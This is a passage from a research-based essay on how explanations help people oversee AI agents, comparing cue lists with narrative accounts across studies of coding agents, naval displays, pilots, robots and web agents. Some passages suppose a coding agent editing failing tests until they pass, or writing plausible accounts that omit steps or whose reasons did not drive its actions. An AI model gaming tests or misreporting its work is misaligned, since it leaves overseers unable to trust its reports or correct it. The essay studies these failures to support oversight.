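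These four signs are only a guess at what would work. A designer would have to test them on records of past commands, including some that users regretted and many that were fine, and drop any sign that was about equally common in both groups.

If a program can work out all four signs, though, it could also draw the conclusion, perhaps more reliably than a person. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg derived a formula from each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a person given the same case twice may judge it differently.

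That is a good argument for letting software block some commands by itself, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. It is weaker when the overseer has information the software lacks. For example, the user may have abandoned Shop last month and no longer want anything in the folder, so the command would be harmless even though it is out of scope. A cue-based explanation lets the user take that into account.

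### What people look at now

The signs people use with today's agents are cruder. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used coding agents daily. The developers planned work with the agent, set limits, watched runs live and reviewed the code afterwards. They found the agent's code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that it was correct. The study does not show how common this shortcut is, because the sample deliberately favoured heavy users and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

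Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard much the same from 12 regular users of AI, not all of them programmers. They judged the agent's work by whether the agent had finished, whether the output looked plausible and whether the application ran. One looked through the work only when something wasn't working. Another would ask for a feature, check a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

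All these signs are quick to read and often accurate, but they show only the result, not what the agent did to get there. If an agent deletes the wrong folder while building a working program, the tests pass, the application runs and the overseer sees nothing unusual.

### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested what happens when the work is wrong but the usual signs look normal. Participants reviewed the work afterwards, so the experiment is evidence about which signs people notice and how they interpret them, not about how fast they can stop a running agent.

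Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it wrote code with a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. For the third, it wrote code that visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The order varied between participants. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand off a task, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

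Excluding one silent-defect task that produced no usable result, participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed it. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done, but their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

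Few of the failures came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to check for.

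One task shows that running a test doesn't always produce evidence of a defect. The agent had to write code that added up a member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero and isn't. This test again compares an expected value with an observed one, but here the participant had to think of the test.

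Participants resolved 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They did extra checking about as often in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised what they had found (19 times, compared with 11). Practice and seeing their earlier results may both have helped. One participant reported suspecting a trap in the questions after the first round. People doing their ordinary work have no particular reason to suspect one.

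Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because only 6 participants were beginners and 7 were advanced, and they rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a product could not identify who needs more help by asking users how confident they are.

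It could not easily find them by measuring their activity either. Participants who resolved a defect spent more of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably separate those who caught a defect from those who missed it. Time on the task did. Those who caught a defect took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defect.

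Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, though not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this pattern holds, a single success is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure. But only six people had a correct task in between, and their defective task always came last in its round, when they may have been tired. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40 percent) as before one (39 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it would be unwise to base a product on it.

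Participants resolved the refund defect 75 percent of the time but another defect only 8 percent of the time, so a different choice of defects could have made the overall figure much higher or lower. They were also writing single functions in a laboratory while wearing camera glasses, and at least one participant said the stakes felt too low to bother. Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but they couldn't hand off a task until the checks passed, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have noticed a warning they were free to ignore.

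### Where cues fail

A silent defect gives an explanation no cue to point to, because everything on the screen looks normal until someone runs the right test. A display can still show where evidence is missing. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could highlight untested requirements in this way, but they did not try this. In a live run, it would help only if the program could compare the requirements with the tests before the agent acted.

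Sometimes a cue is present but the overseer does not know what it means. In five of the tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise that it did. A few words of explanation, such as "balance should be 0", may be enough, but they take time to read. Training takes longer but uses none of the time the overseer has to respond. Klein describes a method called ShadowBox, in which trainees work through a written scenario, choose a response at each decision point and give their reasons, then compare these with the answers of a panel of experts. For overseers, the scenario could be a recorded agent run that stops just before a bad command. Klein also recalls a class of Navy pilots who questioned a colleague who had lost all electrical power shortly after takeoff. They agreed that this had taught them more about the electrical system than memorising a wiring diagram.

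A problem that is harder to fix is that people take a passing check as proof. One participant ran the tests and the required checks, saw both pass and assumed the solution was correct, even though the instructions had warned all participants that the checks were incomplete. A general warning at the start evidently does not prevent this. The warning may work better beside the result, as in "All checks passed. None involve refunds." This is still a cue-based explanation, because the overseer decides whether refunds matter.

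The last weakness is specific to AI agents. A coding agent can produce the signs that people use to judge it. One participant, for example, asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. If the agent has misunderstood what a refund is, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding and pass anyway. Dissanayake and colleagues think such tests can still be useful if the user understands what they cover.

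A designer can avoid part of the problem by taking cues from the file system, browser or version history instead of the agent's account of its work. But a coding agent can often change the files that checks depend on, including the tests. So a green "passed" label needs a cue beside it showing whether the agent has edited the tests since they last failed.

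## Explanations that tell a story

An overseer who sees that a coding agent has edited the tests still has to work out why. The user's request may have made a test out of date, the test may have been wrong all along, or the agent may have failed to fix its code and changed the test until it passed. Someone who has seen a similar case before may recognise the cause at once. Anyone else has to piece together what the agent was trying to do, what got in the way and how it responded. A narrative explanation gives the overseer that story ready-made.

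### Frames and data

*Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) sets out a theory of how people understand events they do not immediately recognise. People start from a viewpoint, however minimal, which the theory calls a frame. A frame may be a story, a map or a familiar routine. The data are the events a person treats as signals. According to Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, people look for a frame that accounts for the data, and the frame then guides their search for more data.

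Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, a guide to a later version of the theory, retells an example from a US Marine exercise. A young sergeant watched a tank cross the desert and take cover, and reported one tank. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank but knew that tanks seldom operate alone. The general checked the places from which a second tank would protect the first and found one there, then found the rest of the company and a camouflaged command post.

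Surprising data make people question their frame. They can keep it, by explaining the surprise away, or replace it. An army captain replaced several while trying to explain why two helicopters had collided on a night exercise. The captain first suspected the crews' night-vision goggles and then, on hearing that the weather had been bad, thought the helicopters had flown into cloud. But they had been below the cloud, and the rear helicopter was carrying a load on a sling, which would have made it slow to stop. This explained the collision, but not why the least agile helicopter was in the rear when it should have been in front.

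The wind had changed, so the formation had to make a U-turn before landing. The helicopter carrying the load had moved to the back so that it could still drop the load in the right place. Nobody had rehearsed the new route. The lead helicopter came in fast and turned, the next two broke away, and the one carrying the load kept going and hit the lead helicopter.

The captain worked this out after the accident, with time to wait for more facts. An overseer with seconds to act has to rely on the first story that comes to mind, which here would have been the one about the goggles.

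According to Commoncog, people build a frame from no more than three or four pieces of data. It also says that the earlier they encounter a misleading piece, the harder it is to recover, although experts recover faster. The opening words of an agent's message may therefore matter most. "Updated an outdated test" and "Changed a failing test" can describe the same edit, but only the second leaves open whether the test was right.

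### Why a good story convinces

Jurors hear evidence out of order and with gaps, and one piece may make sense only in light of another. Pennington and Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a causal story and then choose the verdict that fits the story best. The Open University's *Jury decision making* calls this "story model" the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

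In the model, a story has a standard structure. Something happens that gives a person a goal, the goal leads to actions, and the actions have consequences. Jurors fill in missing parts from what they know about similar events. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, list what makes them believe the result:

- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- Coherence is whether the story is free of contradictions, fits what usually happens in the world and has all its parts.
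- Uniqueness is whether it is the only coherent story available.

An agent that has edited a failing test might report, "The refund test was out of date, so I updated it." This explains the failing test, the edit and the later pass, and it is plausible because tests do go out of date. However, the same events would fit if the agent had changed the test to get rid of an inconvenient failure. To tell which explanation is right, the overseer needs a fact that fits only one of them, such as whether a full refund still brings a customer's balance to zero.

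People might also reach a verdict first and make up a story to justify it. To test this, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side. Each side's evidence came either in the order in which the events had happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had testified (witness order). The percentage of students who chose "guilty" varied as follows:

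| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Everyone received the same content, so rearranging it alone raised the share of guilty verdicts from 31 to 78 percent. Like the captain, the students were reviewing past events. They also heard both sides, whereas an overseer usually gets only the agent's account.

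Under Pennington and Hastie's model, people who hear two good stories should be less sure of either. But students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. A designer therefore can't assume that showing an overseer a second, equally polished account of what an agent did would make the overseer more careful.

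### What a story adds to a list of signs

"Deletes 2,310 files, expected 40" shows that a command is unusual, but not what the agent was trying to do. If the agent has typed the wrong folder name, the overseer can correct it and let the work continue. If the agent has wrongly concluded that the whole project is obsolete, that mistake will probably affect later steps, so stopping the run is safer. A sentence about the agent's goal helps the overseer choose between these responses, if it is accurate.

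Stories can also explain events that no designer foresaw. Designers choose cues by studying past problems, and the officers at the burning pumping station had no similar fire to learn from. An agent may have no cue to show that it ordered from a competitor because a supplier's website was down, but it can explain this in one sentence.

A story read at a quiet moment can also help the overseer know what to expect later, when things are busier. Suppose an agent reports, "I'm copying the photos and will delete the originals once the copies match." If it starts deleting before it has compared anything, the overseer has a good reason to stop it.

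Narrative is perhaps most useful to a person who returns to a task midway. For example, an overseer might approve a travel plan, leave for 40 minutes and come back to find the agent booking a hotel in another town. A cue can flag the town, but a story is needed to explain that the hotels in the first town were full, that the agent moved the train booking to match, and that cancelling the hotel now would leave the traveller with the wrong train. The log also contains this information, but it is spread over many steps, much like the evidence given to the students who heard it in witness order. Pennington and Hastie's experiment suggests that putting events in order makes them easier to use, although it did not involve people returning to a task.

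Errors are also easier to find in a detailed story than in a vague one. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of how investigators had collected the evidence, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies in it. Similarly, an overseer can check the statement "I compared all 2,310 files with the backup", but has little to check in "I made sure everything is safe".

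### How people explain things to each other

In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) examined 73 cases of explaining, looking particularly for ones about complex technology. They distinguish global explaining, about how a device works, from local explaining, about why it just did something surprising. An overseer deciding whether to intervene mostly needs the local kind. In their view, explaining also requires considering what the listener already knows and finding out whether the listener is satisfied.

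*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Lamia Alam that used a simulated medical diagnosis system to compare explanations of particular decisions with explanations of how the system worked. The first kind made users more satisfied at the time, while the second affected how well they felt they understood the system at the end. Written reasons did not increase satisfaction, so Mueller and colleagues suggest that pictures or examples may work better. These results are users' ratings of a diagnosis system, so they do not show that explanations helped anyone catch more errors or stop an agent in time.

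*A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) argues that an explanation should also be open to challenge. Two people can disagree about which features of a situation matter or why, and most AI explanations give the user no way to dispute either. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose how to control traffic on a road network, compared their answer with a computer's, and could change their own before submitting it. This most resembles approving an agent's action in advance, though the experiment involved no agent.

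The computer was sometimes wrong, and participants commonly missed that it had named a different ramp. Its advice could have been sensible for that ramp. A display that put the two ramp names side by side would have helped these participants more than a better story about traffic.

### A briefing in five lines

Weick, an organisational psychologist, proposed a format for short briefings in an article about the 1994 South Canyon fire in Colorado, which killed 14 firefighters. *Two Types of Briefing*, a training page from ERTSAR, credits Klein with the format's name, STICC, which stands for situation, task, intent, concern and calibrate. According to the page, Grand Canyon National Park's search and rescue staff use a version of the format in emergencies and before sending a helicopter to evacuate someone.

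The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Operational Briefings*, the standard US checklist for wildland fire crews, requires much more. Its situation section alone covers location, terrain, fuel, wind, humidity, and the previous, current and expected weather and fire behaviour. A crew can go through all this before a shift, but an overseer watching a live run needs something closer to Weick's format.

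Suppose a user has asked a coding agent to speed up the checkout in the Shop project. The screen shows this message: "Updated an outdated refund test. All tests pass. Publishing the new version now." In the five-part form, it might become:

| Part | Question it answers | Agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What are we facing? | A refund test failed after I changed the checkout. |
| Task | What should happen? | I changed the test and will now publish. |
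| Intent | Why? | You wanted a faster checkout, and the test looked out of date. |
| Concern | What should we watch? | A full refund should bring the balance to 0. Not checked. |
| Calibrate | What do you think? | Has the refund rule changed? |

The first three lines tell a story about a problem, an action and a reason. The concern line is a cue, because it gives an expected value to check and doesn't state a conclusion. If the program around the agent tested a refund before publishing, it could replace this line with "Balance after full refund: 40, expected 0." An overseer who knows the project could act on that line alone. One who has forgotten why refunds matter here could read the situation and intent lines for the reason.

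The concern line is also the one an agent is least likely to get right. An agent that has misunderstood refunds may not realise the balance is worth watching, and may write about page speed instead. A fixed rule could help, such as showing what a test checked before the agent edited it. The overseer would then get the relevant cue even if the agent saw no problem.

The calibrate line raises a different difficulty, because members of a fire crew can answer their leader from what they see around them, while an overseer may have seen little beyond the agent's own account. The answer also comes too late if the agent publishes the new version while the overseer is typing. The question is useful only if the agent waits for a reply, which turns live intervention into approval before an action.

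### How an agent writes its story

An agent's messages usually come from the same language model that chooses its actions. The model generates text one small piece at a time, based on everything in its current input. For an agent, this includes the user's request, the text the model has already written and the results of its tool calls. The narratives it produces take three main forms:

- The *plan* lists the steps the agent intends to take. The model often writes it before the agent has opened a single file or page, so it is partly a forecast, and it may stay on the screen after the agent has departed from it.
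- *Stated reasons* accompany individual actions. When the model writes a reason first, that text becomes part of the input for choosing the action and can influence it, but nothing guarantees that it was the deciding factor. Some products have another model condense the reasoning, so the overseer reads an account of an account.
- The *summary* comes after a group of steps or at the end. The model writes it from whatever record is still in its input. On a long run, the software may have replaced the early steps with a shorter version, and details can disappear before the model writes the summary.

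An overseer can compare a plan with the request, and a summary with the files or the browser. A stated reason is harder to check because there is often nothing outside the model to compare it with. The overseer can see whether the reason fits the action, but a reason can fit an action without having led to it.

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often give reasons for what they did. They can therefore produce a fluent account with a cause and a purpose whether or not the record supports it. An account that matches the record can still be wrong if the record is wrong, as in the pizza order.

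### Where stories fail under time pressure

The first drawback is reading time. The five-part message above has 45 words and takes almost 11 seconds to read, which is longer than the overseer had for everything in the delivery address example. The original status message takes about 3 seconds, but it describes the test as "outdated", which is the claim the overseer needs to question. If the concern line came first, the overseer would get the useful part in under 3 seconds and could stop there.

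A story also gives the overseer only one way to interpret what the agent is doing. In a trial, the opposing lawyer offers the jury another explanation, but an overseer who wants to question the story has to think of one themselves. Their idea of a typical failure may also mislead them. Hastie and Pennington note in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that many jurors picture a kidnapping as a stolen child and a ransom note, and that jurors convict less often when a crime is technically kidnapping but doesn't match this picture. An overseer who expects a failing agent to crash or delete things may likewise fail to stop one that is smoothly filling in the wrong customer's form.

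Readers also fill gaps in a story without noticing. In another of Pennington and Hastie's experiments, participants were more likely to "recognise" a sentence as trial evidence if it belonged to the story behind their verdict, even when it had never been part of the evidence. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reports that nearly half of what jurors discuss in deliberations was never presented as evidence. If an agent writes "Checked the invoice and paid the supplier", the overseer may assume that the agent compared the amount with the original order, and later remember reading that it did.

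Hastie and Pennington add that a consistent, plausible story leads jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of its sources. The four judges they observed in a small pilot paid more attention to credibility, perhaps because of their training. An overseer in a hurry has little chance to weigh credibility, since a status message may not distinguish what a tool returned from what the model inferred or only intended to do. An agent's account may also leave out an awkward step or make a bad one sound reasonable, and even a reviewer with plenty of time can miss an error in an account that looks sensible.

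Finally, a story can leave out a missing check without the reader noticing. In the table of four signs for a deletion command, an empty cell beside "Files with no saved copy" would show that nobody had looked. But the sentence "Removed the old results and tidied up the project" sounds complete whether or not the agent looked for copies. The program can make the gap visible by listing the checks that a deletion requires and adding "Saved copies: not checked" whenever the record of tool calls contains no such check.

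## Experiments that compare explanation formats

The arguments for cues and for stories have so far rested mostly on interviews, accidents and experiments on other questions. Five groups of researchers have given people different displays for the same job and measured how well they did it. The participants were naval officers, commercial pilots, members of the public who helped a stuck robot or approved a spacecraft landing, and technology workers who checked a web agent. Only the web agent ran on a language model, and the technology workers saw its work after it had finished.

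### Matching features and building stories at sea

After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller's *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993) reports interviews, conducted with the critical decision method, with 31 people experienced with AEGIS, the Navy's air-defence system. The interviews yielded 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was going on. The crews made all 103 by feature matching or story building.

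In feature matching, an officer compares what an aircraft is doing with what familiar kinds of aircraft do. In story building, the officer comes up with an explanation for behaviour that fits nothing familiar. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that feature matching accounted for 87 percent of "information transactions" during situation assessment, and story building for 12 percent. These are not percentages of the 103 decisions.

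The split resembles what fire officers reported and suggests that cue displays would get far more use than narrative ones, though they wouldn't necessarily prevent more disasters. Most aircraft near a warship are easy to classify. An officer is most likely to need a story for the few that aren't, which are also the ones a crew might shoot down by mistake.

Morrison and colleagues built displays for both strategies. Three of their panels matter most here:

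- *Track profile* drew an aircraft's height and distance over time, together with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. An officer could see at a glance whether it was climbing, as the crew of the Vincennes could not.
- *Comparison to norms* used coloured squares to show how well each of several measurements fitted the pattern of a known threat.
- *Basis for assessment* gave the system's conclusion about the aircraft, the evidence for and against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to agree. To call an aircraft a threat, for instance, the officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

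The first two panels supported feature matching. The third supported story building by showing the parts of a story, but the officer had to decide whether they were coherent together.

Eight expert teams tried the system in a simulator. Each team ran four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual equipment and two with the new displays added. The officers had to act in real time while the aircraft kept moving, but no AI agent was involved.

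With the new displays, teams identified more of the critical aircraft at the early and middle checks. The difference disappeared by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. Teams were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged less sensor data aloud. They issued about as many warnings as they did without the new displays, which may be a good sign in a peacekeeping mission because a warning can provoke the other side.

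The results for individual panels come from observation and ratings. Officers rated the track profile highly. They considered the basis for assessment panel a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also thought it would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft. They did not like the comparison to norms panel or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

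This result doesn't fit well with a simple preference for cues, because the coloured squares were the panel most like a list of cues. A possible reason is that the squares showed a judgement about each measurement instead of the measurement itself. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that officers who tried earlier versions wanted the raw data before deciding to engage. They had to move a cursor over each square to see its value, whereas the track profile showed the aircraft's actual path.

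The experiment doesn't show how much each panel contributed, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately. Teams with the new displays also saw more information than teams without them, which may explain part of the benefit. Morrison and colleagues say the system increased confidence and reduced workload, but they report no measurement of either. They also suggest that the story panel would be particularly useful to less experienced officers, but they tested only experts.

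### Describing a condition or commanding an action

The designers deliberately made all the Navy panels describe a situation. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a status display, which describes the current situation, from a command display, which gives an instruction without reasons. For a coding agent, "Deleting the whole project. You asked for test results only" is a status message, and "Stop the agent" is a command. Cue-based explanations are short status messages.

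A command saves the time an overseer would spend choosing a response, but an overseer who doubts the command has to work out what situation would justify it. Some displays combine a command with information about the situation. One Navy panel showed each planned action as a bar marking the earliest and latest moment it would be useful, with a pointer for the aircraft's current distance, so the officer could see what to do and why it was time to do it.

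Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status and command displays for pilots flying into ice. Ice can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, in either the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the back). A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by pushing the nose down and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls.

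Pilots often have little information about icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports the project's survey of regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93 percent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although pilots can't always see the tail.

The experiment used 27 commercial pilots, nine in each of three groups. One group had no display, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display showing how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tailplane, and four had none. The displays were right 70 percent of the time. Pilots had to respond in real time, because the simulated aircraft would stall if they took too long.

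Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues give these stall rates, which combine the two display groups:

| Information the pilot had | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No display | 30% |
| Accurate display | 18% |
| Inaccurate display | 89% |

If these rates applied to every icing approach, a display that is right 70 percent of the time would lead to stalls in about 39 percent of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no display. It would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to do as well as no display. The true threshold could be quite different, because Bragg and colleagues don't say how many approaches each percentage is based on, and pilots might follow a more reliable display even more readily when it is wrong.

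Wrong information did the most damage when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with that kind of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, say a command may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of sometimes doing the wrong thing. They say a status display may work better when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

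With an AI agent, the harm from a wrong command usually depends on the command. If the software wrongly recommends a pause, the overseer loses a little time. If it wrongly recommends approving a deletion, the overseer may lose files. So "Pause now", followed by the reason, may be a reasonable exception to the preference for status messages if pausing does no harm. The pilots had no equally safe option because they could not stop the aircraft in flight.

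A status display doesn't prevent a pilot from misreading the situation. A pilot who wrongly believes that the ice is on the wing will choose the response for a wing stall without being told to. The pilots had some independent evidence to check the display against, because they could feel the aircraft shaking. An overseer who sees the agent only through the display has no such evidence.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) also compared forms of decision support with pilots. Its results challenge the assumption that AI decision support should centre on a recommendation, as most of it does. The paper proposes supporting a pilot's whole decision-making process.

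### Helping a stuck robot

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked what untrained people, rather than professionals like the officers and pilots, need to know when a robot gets stuck. Their simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being missing, hidden behind something else or too far away.

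The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The remaining 70 first watched the robot succeed three times, then tried to diagnose six failures with no explanation. After that they saw 12 more failures, with an explanation that depended on their group:

| Group | What the explanation contained | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
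| No explanation | Nothing | 0 words |
| Action | What the robot failed to do | 6 words |
| Action and history | The last step it completed, and what it failed to do | 16 words |
| Cause | What it failed to do, and why | 13 words |
| Cause and history | The last step it completed, what it failed to do, and why | 24 words |

The lengths are for a robot that could not find a hidden object. For each failure, participants had to identify the cause and a solution. The robot had already halted and would wait, so the task most resembles correcting a paused agent. Participants had no deadline, and the researchers didn't measure speed or confidence.

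People who learned the cause became better at identifying the failure than people who received no explanation or who learned only what the robot had failed to do. They were also clearly better at choosing a solution than people who received no explanation, but the paper doesn't report a clear advantage over the shorter message. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier study in the same line of work, did find that advantage. "Robot could not find the object" is therefore a poor message, even though it is true and quick to read, because it describes only the symptom and the person has to guess the cause.

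Das and colleagues recommend the longest explanation, which gives both the cause and the last completed step. People who saw it had the highest scores, particularly when the fault was inside the robot and not visible in the picture. They scored significantly higher than people who saw explanations without a cause, but Das and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the longest explanation and the cause alone. The longest explanation takes almost 6 seconds to read, compared with about 3 for the cause alone. An overseer in a hurry would probably do better with the cause alone, and could open the history if that wasn't enough.

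A more basic reason for caution is that the researchers knew what had gone wrong when they wrote the explanations, so an explanation that gave the cause almost gave participants the answer. The experiment shows that people can use a correct diagnosis but not what they would do with a wrong one, which is an important omission given the icing results.

Das and colleagues moved closer to real conditions by training a model to write the longest kind of explanation from the robot's data. In an office the model had not seen before, its explanations matched the correct text about 82 percent of the time on average. They then tested the best version of the model with 41 people, who did about as well with its explanations as with the handwritten ones. Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

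### Showing the situation or defending the recommendation

An AI system can support a recommended action either by giving its reasons or by showing the person the circumstances and letting them judge whether the recommendation makes sense. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues against offering a recommendation by itself. If the recommendation matches what the person already thought, they become more confident, perhaps wrongly, and if it doesn't, they may reconsider. Either way, they get no further help with the decision.

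*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared giving people the reasons for a computer's recommendation with giving them the circumstances of the task. Each of 180 online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and a computer proposed a path for landing a probe. The participant could carry out the landing or abort it. This choice resembled approving an agent's action before it happens, and it had no time limit.

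Each trial went through these steps:

1. Participants in the context groups saw three screens about the landing conditions, including the weather and the expected angle of entry. They judged whether conditions were safe and then learned the computer's judgement, which at this stage was always right.
2. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed path, covering things such as heating and acceleration, and made a first decision.
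3. The computer revealed its recommendation. Participants in the explanation groups also saw one sentence of reasons, for example that the heating looked risky and the acceleration looked bad.
4. Everyone made a final decision.

One group received only the context, one only the explanation, one both and one neither. The computer's recommendation was right in 60 percent of the trials and failed under particular weather conditions. When it was wrong, the one-sentence explanation still supported it by citing charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation.

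Participants given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision about 70 percent of the time. Those given either or both were right about 80 percent of the time, and accuracy did not differ significantly among these three groups. Participants who saw only the explanation were somewhat more likely to change their first decision to match the computer's. Those who saw the context relied on the computer less and were better at working out when it was wrong. Even with support, people agreed with about 40 percent of the wrong recommendations.

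The evidence for the difference in deference is weaker than the paper's reported p-value suggests. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the formats had no effect. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The context groups also had an advantage that has little to do with format. The computer failed in certain weather, and only they saw the weather. A fairer conclusion is that people judge a recommendation better when they can see the conditions that make it unreliable. For a web agent, one such condition might be that it read the page before the page finished loading. A designer who doesn't know when the agent tends to fail can't be sure which context to show.

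Srivastava and Feigh took the results for the context-only and no-support groups from their earlier experiments, so they did not recruit all four groups together. One of those experiments, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), found that giving context at the start improved the awareness shared by the person and the system. In that experiment the system's recommendations were always right.

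Participants took longer when they were given extra information, though the largest delays came from having to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain. The exact times are hard to trust because the 2024 paper gives the average for the unsupported group as roughly 3 seconds per trial, which seems too short to read six charts and make two decisions. Participants with support rated their own performance slightly but not significantly higher than those without it, and context and explanation raised these ratings about equally.

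### Three views of a web agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the comparison that most resembles overseeing today's agents. In their first study, participants often missed choices the agent had made without asking. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and three of them noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and two of the twelve participants noticed.

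In the next study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished run:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation view* explained the answer in a short text, with links from its claims to the screenshots behind them.
- The *specification view* listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true if the answer is right, and software could write it before the run. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement is that the search covers Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

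The flowchart is most like a narrative because it shows the agent's actions in order. The citation view is a narrative with evidence attached. The specification view is closer to a set of cues, because each requirement gives the reviewer an expected result to compare with what the agent found.

Twelve people each used all three views to judge whether the agent's answers were right, and they could also open the full trace. They reviewed the agent's work after it had finished, and they thought aloud, which lengthened their times.

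| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Correct judgements overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Participants were most accurate with the specification view, but they took about a third longer than with the other views. They also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation view. Some found the specification view's list disconnected from the sequence of the agent's actions. So part of their accuracy with it may have come from being prompted to check the full trace.

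The differences are less certain than the percentages suggest. For wrong answers, they correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so six judgements separate the best view from the worst. Each view also had its own tasks, and the specification view may have had easier ones. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

On average, participants liked the specification view slightly more than the citation view, and liked the full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace ranked first.

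### A faster interface that caught no more errors

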